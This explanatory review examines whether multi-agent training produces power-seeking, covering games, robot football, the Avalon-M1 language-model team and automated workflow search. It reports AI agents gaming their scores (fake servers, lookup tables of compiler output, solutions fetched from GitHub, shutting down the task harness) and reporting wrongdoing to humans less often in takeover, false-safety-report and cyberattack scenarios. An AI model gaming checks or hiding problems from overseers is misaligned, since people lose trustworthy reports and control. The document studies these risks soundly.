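A slower process adjusted the tables. It started with 30 agents whose tables had random values, and regularly estimated how often two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If one agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's network and table, and the process sometimes raised or lowered the copied values by 20%. The process therefore used wins to select the internal rewards that trained the agents. Over time, the reward for picking up the flag fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opposing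 team's capture both doubled.

After about 450,000 games, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than two human players. Two professional game testers learned to beat a pair of agents consistently on one fixed map by working out the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. But when the maps changed from match to match, the testers won only 25% of the time, even after 12 hours of practice.

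The agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped doing this and spent more time defending their own base. Because they trained with different partners, they couldn't rely on one teammate's habits as the Hanabi agents did. They could also play with humans. In the tournament, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

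These agents are a useful contrast for step 1. Teammates could have different internal rewards, and no process searched for the best joint policy for a particular pair. The agents still worked together, probably because they were selected by how often their teams won, with teammates drawn from the rest of the population. Rewards that made an agent a good teammate would therefore tend to spread. Teamwork is thus not a reliable sign that agents trained on one shared reward. Training can also select for one thing, winning, while giving each agent a different reward to learn from.

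### Football and robots

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) later applied similar methods to football in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*. They trained a strategy for four-legged robots in simulation, using a team version of PPO and self-play. The robots learned to pass, intercept the ball and change roles as the game developed. This teamwork evidently carried over to physical robots, which played on real indoor and outdoor pitches, against one another and with humans, without a central controller.

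A team can also improve without its members tracking each other individually. Taourirte and Mia (2025) tested several methods in simulated four-a-side robot football. Teams trained with ordinary PPO scored 4.32 goals on average, and those trained with a version that separated strategy from immediate actions scored 5.26. The average rose to 5.93 when each robot also treated the other robots as one average player.

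Larger teams have needed more help from their designers. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), most earlier work on the Google Research Football simulator used only a few players, such as three against one. TiZero, a system for the full game, relied on hand-made sequences of training tasks, extra rewards and limits on the players' actions.

### Gold, boxes and trapped opponents

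Some of these behaviours look like the power-seeking in step 3. OpenAI Five accumulated gold, and the hiders took control of the boxes and ramps. The gold is weaker evidence because the heroes were rewarded directly for collecting it. A hero received 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 5 points for winning, so before the blending and other adjustments, about 830 gold gave as much reward as a victory.

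OpenAI also trained a version that was rewarded only for winning or losing, so gold was useful only for winning. This version learned much more slowly, but it could consistently beat a hand-written program and coordinated its fights well late in the game. Berner and colleagues thought it played the opening less effectively. Players usually spend the opening building up gold and experience, so it is unclear from this experiment how much a team gathers without a reward for gathering.

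The agents' time horizon was also short. OpenAI raised the period over which they valued future rewards from 1 minute to 14, which was still less than a third of a typical match, and nothing a team gained in one match carried over to the next. The final team also used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. A team with a strong general preference for keeping its options open would probably have held on to them longer, though using them early may simply be good play.

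The boxes and ramps are better evidence, because the hiders received no reward for controlling them. When Baker and colleagues also rewarded hiders for eating food while out of sight, the hiders built their shelters around the food. In another game, the hiders' only goal was to stop the seekers from eating. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move and trapped them there with boxes. This is a small example of a team disempowering its opponents because this helps it achieve its assigned goal.

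The hiders' use of boxes for several goals fits the thesis of instrumental convergence. But boxes were among the few useful objects in these worlds, and in the last game every piece of food that a seeker ate counted against the hiders. When food appeared over a wider area, the hiders ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves instead of seizing everything they could use.

None of these experiments gave a trained team a new goal, without retraining it, to see whether it would keep gathering the same things. The closest test retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. They learned faster than untrained agents on three, but slightly more slowly when the task was to build a shelter around an object. A general tendency to collect and use boxes should have helped with that task. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be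 easily reused.

Teams trained on games also do not always learn to expand. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) trained teams in a five-a-side combat game with rewards that included winning, killing opponents and healing allies. Without a penalty for standing in their home zone, the teams learned to hide there, and most of their healing went to allies already at full health. The final reward included the penalty and counted only healing that restored missing health.

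## Language-model teams trained on one reward

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents shared one network and one reward, and learned to divide their work. Avalon-M1 applies the same approach to a language model. Its agents also write down their reasoning, which makes it easier to study whether training on the team's score gives them a broader goal of helping their group.

### How Avalon-M1 learns

The CEO agent reads the task and chooses the specialists' roles. Because every role uses the same 120-billion-parameter model, a "Data Engineer" and a "Quantitative Analyst" differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Each agent can use the message board and read the full record of any teammate's reasoning and actions, so the team could share nearly everything its members know. However, reading takes time and fills a limited memory.

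Let rᵢₖₜ be the reward that agent k earns at token t of run i, for example by submitting code that passes a test. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The team's return is the plain sum over all agents and tokens:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Σₜ rᵢₖₜ.

Zarov and colleagues compare this return with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. The result multiplies the update for every token that any member wrote, including messages that didn't help. This is the same policy gradient used for simpler teams, except that one number now applies to hours of work by up to nine agents.

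A deadline gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. The return counts only what the team earns before time runs out, so a team that gets more done per hour scores higher. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during the 200 training steps.

Each run also has a maximum number of hires, between zero and eight, and training subtracts a penalty for every place the CEO leaves unfilled. Avalon-M1's CEO therefore has a direct incentive to hire up to the limit, which the software enforces. This means a large team is not evidence that the model values extra agents as a means to other ends, which matters for the developers' warning about collectives seizing resources.

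The 147 environments include programming, science, finance and games. Teams trained more often in environments where scores were changing quickly. In environments where teams managed money, Zarov and colleagues used a different update rule that made the agents more cautious about losing everything. A single process trained the whole joint policy, as step 1 of the argument requires, but the mixture of scores it optimized kept changing.

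### What a team adds

After training, teams with up to eight hires beat a single copy of the model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. But the teams wrote several times as much text, so Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight copies attempted the task separately, and the same model picked one of their answers.

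| Benchmark | One agent | Team with up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (facts that are hard to find) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
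| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where teams helped, the single agent with extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate attempts came within a point of the teams on average. Working together helped most on tasks that had to be split up, such as those in JobBench. The teams' clearest advantage was speed. They reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed with extra tokens, and just over half the time the separate attempts took.

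These comparisons also bear on step 2, because they suggest that the trained joint policy was probably not the best one available. A CEO could hire eight specialists, have each attempt the whole question alone, and choose among their answers. On BrowseComp-Internal, this simple plan scored almost eight points more than the trained teams. It took longer, but stayed well within the tests' 12-hour limit. Part of the gap may be chance, since there were only 150 questions.

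Adding agents also did not always help. JobBench scores rose steadily with the number of hires, but scores on olympiad proofs peaked at 45.2% with four hires and fell to 39.0% with eight. On a set of 51 hard programming tasks, teams scored 35.3% with two hires and 23.5% with eight. If a future team learned to acquire more agents because they raise its score, that strategy would work much better on some tasks than on others.

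Training taught the model something about working in an organisation. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average with up to eight hires than when working alone in the same software. Zarov and colleagues caution that other models may simply have had trouble with the unfamiliar tools.

### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

Early in training, all the specialists usually reported to the CEO. Later, CEOs often hired a lead as well. In 15 environments where teams built software, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read a lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the CEO relied on it to follow the team's progress. But leads did about twice as much production work as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest, so they were not mainly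 managers.

Teams also checked more of their own work. The share with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In one mathematics task, a critic refuted a teammate's lemma with a counterexample, and the team submitted another member's proof, which earned full marks. Over the same period, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from about 10% to nearly 60%.

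A shared reward makes it worthwhile for agents to offer help and review each other's work. But offers of help may have increased partly because the average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, which gave agents more opportunities to make them. Longer runs are less likely to explain the increase in peer review, because the amount of reviewing per hour tripled.

The hierarchy is harder to interpret, because the software imposes a CEO and the model had already learned about organisations from human writing. Zarov and colleagues also cite a team of a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents, made by Anthropic, that settled into two tiers within a single task, without training between steps. A hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that a shared reward has turned a group into one agent.

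### Finding ways around the task

Training also taught the agents to raise their scores in ways the developers did not intend. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to 114 sets of environment code during the run, many of them to stop agents from earning points without doing the work. One team had to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program only started a server written in Python. An agent that had to write a C compiler ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

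When developers blocked one shortcut, agents often found another. After the developers removed the solutions from the stored history of some programming projects, agents fetched them from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, and the others averaged 0.05. Some agents also interfered with the software that ran their tasks. For example, some ended their own sessions by shutting down the program that carried out their commands.

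This is good evidence that training selected for the score rather than the intended task. It is weaker evidence about teams in particular, because single agents exploit scoring flaws too. The tricks were also specific to each grader. A stored table of compiler results, for example, helps with only one task, unlike the resources in the power-seeking argument, which are supposed to help with many.

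### Cooperation outside training

If the shared reward had taught the model a general goal of helping its group, its copies should cooperate in new situations. Zarov and colleagues tested this at ten points between training steps 50 and 200, running each scenario 30 times at each point.

In a *public-goods game*, players choose how much to put into a pool that benefits everyone, but each player does better by keeping its tokens. Contributions averaged 49% of the players' tokens at step 50 and peaked at 81% at step 100. They fell to 31% at step 150 and rose back to about half by the end. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

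A *stag hunt* has no such conflict between individual and group. Each of eight agents chooses between a hare, which guarantees four tokens, and a stag, which is worth more but only if at least six agents choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Groups succeeded in almost all of their three rounds at step 50, but in only about half by step 200.

A single controller would choose the stag for all eight agents. The copies had the same weights and good reason to expect one another to reason similarly, yet they often failed to coordinate. In explaining their choices, they increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that others would not join, but their explanations did not become more selfish. Their choices did tend to match. At least six agents chose the stag more often than the 24% of the time expected if each had chosen it independently with probability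 0.56.

Another scenario put eight agents in a sealed habitat with too little breathing gas, so two had to leave for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in every run up to step 190, but at step 200 the gas ran out in 2 of 30 runs. The crew had drawn lots, but most of those chosen declined to leave and nobody else volunteered. One of them had written, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should."

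In a game between two teams, agents at step 50 spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. The share fell to about 2% around step 150, then rose to 10–12%. Most of the freed tokens went to the agents themselves or to their own team. A pool that would have helped both teams never received more than 1% of tokens.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training did not make the model simply selfish or simply collective-minded. Cooperation lasted when rules enforced it or when it brought a benefit within the episode, but it declined when it depended on trust. In the public-goods game, a low contribution could mean that the model had learned to pursue whatever score the current task sets, since that game scores players individually. The stag hunt and the sealed habitat are stronger evidence against a general team goal, because the groups sometimes failed even when cooperation was clearly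 best for the whole group.

These results cannot show that the *collective* reward caused the changes. The tests began at step 50, so they did not measure the model before reinforcement learning. Zarov and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison. Perhaps any long training run under a deadline would have produced the same caution.

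### Control and reporting

Three further scenarios tested whether groups of agents would take part in something harmful and whether they would report it to a human. The cyberattack scenario reconstructs a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
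|---|---|---|---|
| The agents can revoke a human committee's control | No agent did so | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| The agents' employer wants them to sign a false safety report | At least 99% of agents refused to sign | 68% of agents | 36–38% around step 170, then 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents plan a cyberattack to pass an unsolvable evaluation | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 20% of runs at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 |

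The takeover scenario involved 2,400 agents in 300 runs. Between 88% and 98% of them considered taking control at each point in training, but none did. This counts against the idea that training on a team score quickly produces a general drive for power. It is weaker evidence about a team that could raise its actual training score by taking control. The model is also much less capable than the strongest models.

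Reporting fell and stayed lower in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, while in the whistleblowing scenario it dipped and then partly recovered. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack runs, at least one agent nearly always considered alerting the evaluators until late in training, but at step 200 this happened only 70% of the time. The late cyberattack results are harder to interpret because, in the last three tests, a different version of the model played the agents who urged the others to attack.

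Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity". They tentatively attribute it to training that never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. The update rule makes this plausible, because a report to an outsider takes time under a deadline and earns no reward. Agents could lose the habit of reporting without having any goal beyond the task, such as avoiding oversight. But for the people responsible for a team, the effect could be much the same as if it were hiding something. The cause may not be specific to teams, since other researchers found that single agents also report wrongdoing less often when their tasks are complex and they have more alternatives.

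### Which parts to train

Avalon-M1 trains every role and scores every role by the team's result. Many other methods train only some roles, score them differently, or both. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works on language-model teams and related topics, and classifies 10 as using a shared reward and 15 as combining several signals.

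*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) trains several models to answer a question separately and then discuss it. A verifier scores both the answer and the discussion, with extra credit for correcting or persuading others. Several other methods adapt GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces the better attempts in a group, much as Avalon-M1's training does. *Dr. MAS* (2026) adjusts how GRPO determines which attempts are better for each agent. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores individual messages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose team training includes a bonus for collaborating.

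| Design | Which weights learn | What the learning signal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1 | One model in every role | The team's return, less penalties |
| Kimi K2.5 | Only the orchestrator, which plans and delegates | How well the orchestrator uses its frozen helpers |
| Park and colleagues | A separate set of added weights for each agent | The team's answer and discussion |
| *Dr. MAS* | One shared model or separate ones | The team's result, compared with each agent's own average |
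| Li and colleagues | Both a Thinker and a Solver | For the Thinker, the difference its contribution makes |
| Chen and colleagues | One model in every role | The information in each message and its use in private answers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The model in its team mode | The task result, plus a collaboration bonus and less a time penalty |

The clearest contrast is Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, according to Zhang. The frozen sub-agents are part of the orchestrator's environment, like any other tool. Theorems about a single agent fit this design more directly than they fit Avalon-M1, but they apply to the orchestrator rather than to the whole team. If training produced a tendency to gather helpers or computing power, it would be in one trained policy that developers could examine.

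In Li and colleagues' experiments on individual credit, a Thinker drafts some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = R(team) − R(Solver alone).

A Thinker that contributes nothing to a correct answer gets full credit under a shared reward, but none under this formula if the Solver would also have succeeded alone. Like COMA's comparison, the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the Solver's separate attempt does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Its benefits were uneven. With one small model, accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 78.0% under the shared reward to 79.4%, but on a harder 30-problem test the number of correct answers fell from four to two. The method also needs extra computation.

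*Dr. MAS* addresses a related problem. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward μ from a result and divides by the standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ)/σ.

If all agents share one average reward, an agent that the team calls only for hard questions will usually seem to have done badly. *Dr. MAS* gives each agent its own mean and standard deviation, which made training more stable and improved final performance. With a shared average, training was unstable and performance improved slowly.

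Chen and colleagues move further away from a pure team score. Their agents each see part of a table of ratings and have to identify the best option. The team's uncertainty is

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows),

and a message earns a reward for reducing Φ. For example, a true report that raises one teammate's probability for the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 is worth one bit. On seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, with a maximum combined score of 700, this training raised the totals of three models by between 25 and 32 points. Training on the final team result alone raised them by between 2 and 11. A team score may therefore be a poor way to teach agents to communicate, even when the developers ultimately care only about the team's results.

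The DeepSeek model's reward encourages agents to delegate and send messages, much as Avalon-M1's penalty encourages hiring. In preliminary tests with an eight-hour deadline, its teams scored 30.0% on a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs, against 20.4% for a single agent. Both had the same time limit, but the teams had more agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared the same model's teams of ten with ten independent agents on eight tasks. The teams did better on three and tied on three. Independent agents led slightly on one, and on another they led until both groups reached the maximum score. The results for Avalon-M1 were roughly similar, in that working together helped on some tasks but was no better than separate attempts on others.

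### When joint training helps

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team's members need to learn together. Besides training the team, they trained a single agent and put copies of it in every role, because comparing a trained team with an untrained one would not show whether learning together mattered. They tested three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

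Joint training improved every team over its untrained version. But in teams that voted on an answer, or where an orchestrator assigned work to several solvers, copies of the separately trained agent did as well as the jointly trained agents or better. The only jointly trained team that beat these copies paired a generator with an evaluator that could send answers back for revision, and gave each role its own trainable weights. In mathematics, this pair did better at all three model sizes. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the pair's accuracy from 28.7% to 57.6%, while the separately trained agent scored 49.9% with a single response.

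The pair had learned a joint strategy. Each response had a maximum length, and the evaluator learned to send back answers that were cut off. The generator learned to finish on its first attempt mainly when its answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish on a later turn. Neither habit would be much use without the other. But the strategy was quite simple. For the two larger models, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator, and allowing the single agent a longer response closed most of its gap with the pair.

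Zeng and colleagues suggest that joint training can help when agents respond to one another over several turns. This may explain why Park and colleagues, whose agents hold discussions, found that training models separately was not enough. It also limits what step 1 can establish, because a single process may train the whole team on one score and still find little that separate training would not.

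Sharing weights had mixed effects. A shared model usually learned more slowly in mathematics, because training averaged the update for each response over its length. A short verdict could influence the weights as much as a long solution, so the problem-solving roles received too little of the training signal. When Zeng and colleagues corrected this imbalance in one voting team, the shared model learned almost as fast as separate models and reached about the same accuracy.

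Separate weights caused a different problem in several teams with parallel solvers, where accuracy peaked and then declined as the solvers' behaviour became less stable. The solvers' weights received one update for each solver at every training step, and combining these updates into one delayed the decline. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once, on tasks without tools, so larger models on longer tasks may behave differently. All these teams trained on the same kind of reward, a correct final answer, but what they learned depended on how training divided the updates among their members.

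## Automated search for agent workflows

Unlike joint training, workflow search doesn't change the agents' weights, only the system around them. It fits step 1 of the argument well, because one procedure compares whole systems on one metric. It is harder to determine how strongly the search optimizes and what kind of system it produces.

### The search problem

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, describe a workflow as a set of model calls with connections between them. Each call has a model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. If S is the set of possible workflows, the goal is to find

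W* = argmax E[score of W on task x], over all W in S,

where E averages over tasks of some kind, such as school mathematics problems. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so a search estimates it on a sample of tasks with known answers, called the *validation set*.

When the models are frozen, a workflow determines how each agent responds to its inputs, so choosing a workflow means choosing a joint policy. But the search space S contains only the joint policies that existing models can carry out with the right prompts, so even the best workflow in S may fall well short of what training could achieve.

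### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced a method called Meta Agent Search (often called ADAS, after the paper). One language model, the "meta agent", writes programs that call another model:

1. An archive starts with known designs, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or having several copies of a model debate.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a Python function. It then reviews its own proposal twice, checking for novelty and mistakes.
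3. The program answers the validation questions. If it crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
4. The program goes into the archive with its score, and the cycle repeats.

The searches lasted only 25 or 30 rounds. GPT-4 wrote the programs, and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them. A run cost about $300 to $500.

| Test | Validation questions | Best hand-made design | Winner of the search |
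|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 128 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 128 | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Questions from many subjects | 128 | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 32 | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The last two gains are small given the margin of error of about three points on each score. The winning programs were also not the best possible. When Hu, Lu and Clune repeated the mathematics search with an empty archive, the search found a program that scored 67.5%, compared with 53.4% when it started with human designs. This is direct evidence against step 2, at least for that search.

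Some of the winning programs mainly compensated for one model's weaknesses. On a set of grid puzzles, the best program had GPT-3.5 write five solutions, collect criticism from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revise each solution up to three times, and combine the best three. It solved 13.7% of the puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made design. With the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same program solved 38.7%, slightly less than the 39.3% solved by a simple hand-made loop of criticism and revision. Another program from the search, which used simpler feedback, solved 48.3%.

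### Trees, graphs and supernets

AFlow organizes its candidates as a tree, in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is one change to it. The search begins with a blank template. In each round, it picks a parent from the template and the best workflows so far, choosing workflow i with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where n is the number of workflows to choose from, sᵢ is a workflow's score, s_max is the highest score, and α sets how strongly scores count. With λ = 0.2, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly, so weak workflows still get a chance. A language model then makes one change to the parent, after reading which earlier changes to it helped or hurt. The search runs the new workflow five times on the validation set, records the result with the parent, and stops after at most 20 rounds.

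In one search on school mathematics, a new reviewing step lowered accuracy because it changed answers without further reasoning. Adding a step to rephrase the problems also failed because the rephrasing overemphasized discounts. The tree let the search return to an earlier workflow after such failures. Across six benchmarks, the workflows AFlow selected averaged 80.3% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-designed method and 72.8% for the model alone.

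*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches over which agents send their output to which others. With d possible connections, there are 2ᵈ ways to switch them on or off, or about 10³⁰ for d = 100. That is too many to test one by one, so GPTSwarm learns a probability for each connection. It samples graphs, scores them, and raises the probability of the connections in high-scoring graphs. This is the policy-gradient rule used to train teams, but it adjusts these probabilities rather than a model's weights.

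On small crosswords, ten rounds of search, with 20 graphs per round, raised accuracy from 46.5% to 57.5%. Random graphs with about as many connections scored 51.0%, so the pattern of connections probably mattered, although Zhuge and colleagues optimized and tested on the same 20 puzzles. In another experiment, half the agents had instructions to give wrong answers. The search learned to exclude their influence, and the group's score recovered to about that of a single honest agent but no higher. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that this kind of search did more to reduce the cost of running a densely connected group than to improve its answers, and that better prompts contributed more.

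Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, argue that no single workflow suits every question. Their *supernet* is a probability distribution over workflows. A controller network reads each question and picks building blocks, such as a debate or a tool-using agent, for up to four layers. It can stop early if the question looks easy. Training maximizes

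E[U − λC],

where U measures the quality of the answer, C is the cost of the model calls, and λ sets the price of that cost. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the supernet scored 51.8% and AFlow 51.3%, but training the supernet cost $3.38 against AFlow's $22.50.

Both later groups reran Meta Agent Search, and the systems it selected scored lower on average than the plain model, with 67.2% against 72.8% in the AFlow tests and 75.1% against 77.5% in the supernet tests. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so these rankings deserve some caution. Still, searching on a metric evidently does not guarantee a system that scores well on it.

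### Whether the search learns from its own results

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, October 2025) tested how much a meta agent gains from its archive by comparing three versions of the search. The *cumulative* version shows the meta agent every earlier design, as Hu, Lu and Clune did. The *parallel* version shows it only the seven designs in the initial library, so new designs don't influence later ones. The *evolutionary* version shows it the seven best designs so far. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks and three runs.

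| What the meta agent sees | Winner's score on the questions used in the search | Winner's score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the initial library | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

All three searches improved on the best design from the initial library, which scored 49.0 on new questions. But the meta agent did worse when it saw all its previous attempts than when it saw none. The evolutionary version scored slightly higher than this second approach during the search, but slightly lower on new questions. In these experiments, using feedback from earlier attempts did little better than writing many programs independently and keeping the best.

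The programs also tended to get the same questions right, which limits the benefit of combining them. They cost more to run than the initial designs. On two of the four benchmarks, the parallel search would pay for itself after about 15,000 questions by lowering the total cost per correct answer. On the other two, and with the other versions of the search, El and colleagues found that the gains never justified the cost.

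### Self-rewriting agents and trained designers

In some newer systems, the agent being designed is also the designer. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The edited versions join an archive, and the system picks parents from it for further edits. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The 2025 system tests its changes instead. Its agents cannot edit the outer loop that maintains the archive and chooses the parents.

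Later work changes how such a system chooses and makes its edits. An agent with a high benchmark score is not necessarily good at producing better successors. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this mismatch by rating an agent partly on how well its descendants perform. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems usually based an edit on one agent's failure. Selecting agents for their descendants' success is a step towards selecting for skill at improving software, which is useful across many tasks.

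Other systems train the designer with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforced Collaboration in Multi-Agent Flow Networks* (2026), a frozen planner breaks a task into steps, and a trained policy chooses which agent carries out each one. As with Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, theorems about a single agent would apply more directly to this policy than to the whole team.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFactory*, search over models and workflows together. In each round, a language model proposes a plan, fine-tunes a small model on a dataset of its choice, and writes a workflow in code. The search ends when the system meets its targets for accuracy and cost, or after 20 rounds. On a Chinese finance exam, it went through these stages:

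| Rounds | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One direct call to a model | 62.3% |
| 1–4 | Several experts check one another's answers | 66.7% |
| 5 | Fine-tuning on financial data | 72.5% |
| 11 | Adding mathematical data to the fine-tuning | 74.6% |
| 13–17 | Several lines of reasoning, then cheaper calls | Above the 75% target |

The last stage cut the cost from $1.14 to $0.60, and the search stopped because it had met both targets. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, AgentFactory scored 65.4% on a medical exam, while AFlow scored 45.8%. However, AgentFactory could fine-tune its models and AFlow could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. In the same tests, Meta Agent Search beat plain GPT-4o-mini, averaging about 77% against 68%.

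AgentFactory weakens the distinction between training and search, but doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning fits the model to example answers, and only the outer search uses the whole system's score. Unlike in Avalon-M1, no gradient from that score updates the model's weights.

### How much optimization a search supplies

The simplest search draws N candidates independently and keeps the best. A particular workflow can win only if one of the N draws produces it, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. If a meta agent would write some program once in a million attempts, a search with 30 candidates has at most a 30-in-a-million chance of selecting that program. Each doubling of a workflow's probability counts as one bit of selection, so keeping the best of N supplies at most log₂ N bits.

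If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean, and searching over more candidates adds little to that margin.

| Candidates | Most bits that selection can supply | Average lead of the best over the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

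Gradient training can apply far more optimization pressure than this kind of search. Thirty programs that each answer 128 questions produce 3,840 graded answers, but the final choice uses them only to pick one program out of 30. Gradient training can use each graded answer to adjust the weights, and the adjustments accumulate. If every update doubled the odds of a rare behaviour, 20 updates would raise them from one in a million to about even. Real updates are noisier, and the behaviour has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it, but picking the best of 30 independent candidates could not have a comparable effect.

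The limit of log₂ N bits does not apply to a search that learns from its results. A score on 128 questions can take 129 values, so it carries up to about 7 bits, and 30 such scores carry up to about 210 bits. AFlow's designer also receives the wrong answers. Experiments by El and colleagues suggest that meta agents used little of this information, but the evolutionary and self-rewriting systems can build on their highest-scoring designs over many generations, which makes them more like gradient training.

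The limit also doesn't cover what the designer already knows, because it bounds only what selection adds to the designer's proposals. A capable model can work out what would score well before testing anything. In AgentFactory, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the designer raised the average score by about ten points, with the same maximum of 20 rounds. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than either, so a short search today may optimize harder than its number of candidates suggests.

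### Overfitting to the validation set

A search selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose 30 workflows each have a true accuracy of 50%. On a sample of 128 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the winner would average about 59% during the search but 50% on new questions. In practice the workflows answer the same questions, so their errors partly coincide and the effect is usually smaller.

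Suppose the workflows' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The winner's measured lead over the average would be about 13 points, but only half of it would be real. Testing more candidates would increase both the real and illusory parts of the lead, while a larger validation set would reduce only the illusory part.

El and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their evolutionary searches, the winning workflows' average score on questions from many subjects fell from 76.6 during the search to 65.8 on new questions. On graduate-level science it fell from 33.8 to 28.5, below the 30.0 that the best initial design achieved. Some of these drops may have come from harder test questions. The score hardly fell in reading comprehension, from 74.4 to 73.2, so the gains there were mostly genuine. This is a problem for step 2 because the workflow that scores highest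 in a search on one small sample may not be close to the best for the task.

### What the winner is

The search usually selects a short, fixed program. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a run of AFlow, used for comparison. After 20 rounds, which cost about $44, AFlow produced a Python script that drafts an answer, refines it and checks that it uses the necessary tools. In one of Meta Agent Search's programs, four simulated scientists answer a question, criticize one another and revise their answers, and then a final call chooses among their answers. Neither program contains the search that produced it, which has ended by the time the program runs. The models' weights are unchanged, and the scientists' calls end when the program returns an answer.

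The power-seeking theorems barely apply here. A workflow search can be retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, but only among outcomes that the candidate programs can reach. Hu, Lu and Clune tested programs only on questions that they answer in one go. Such a program has no equivalent of the hub, where a team could keep its options open, because it can't carry anything it gains on one question over to the next.

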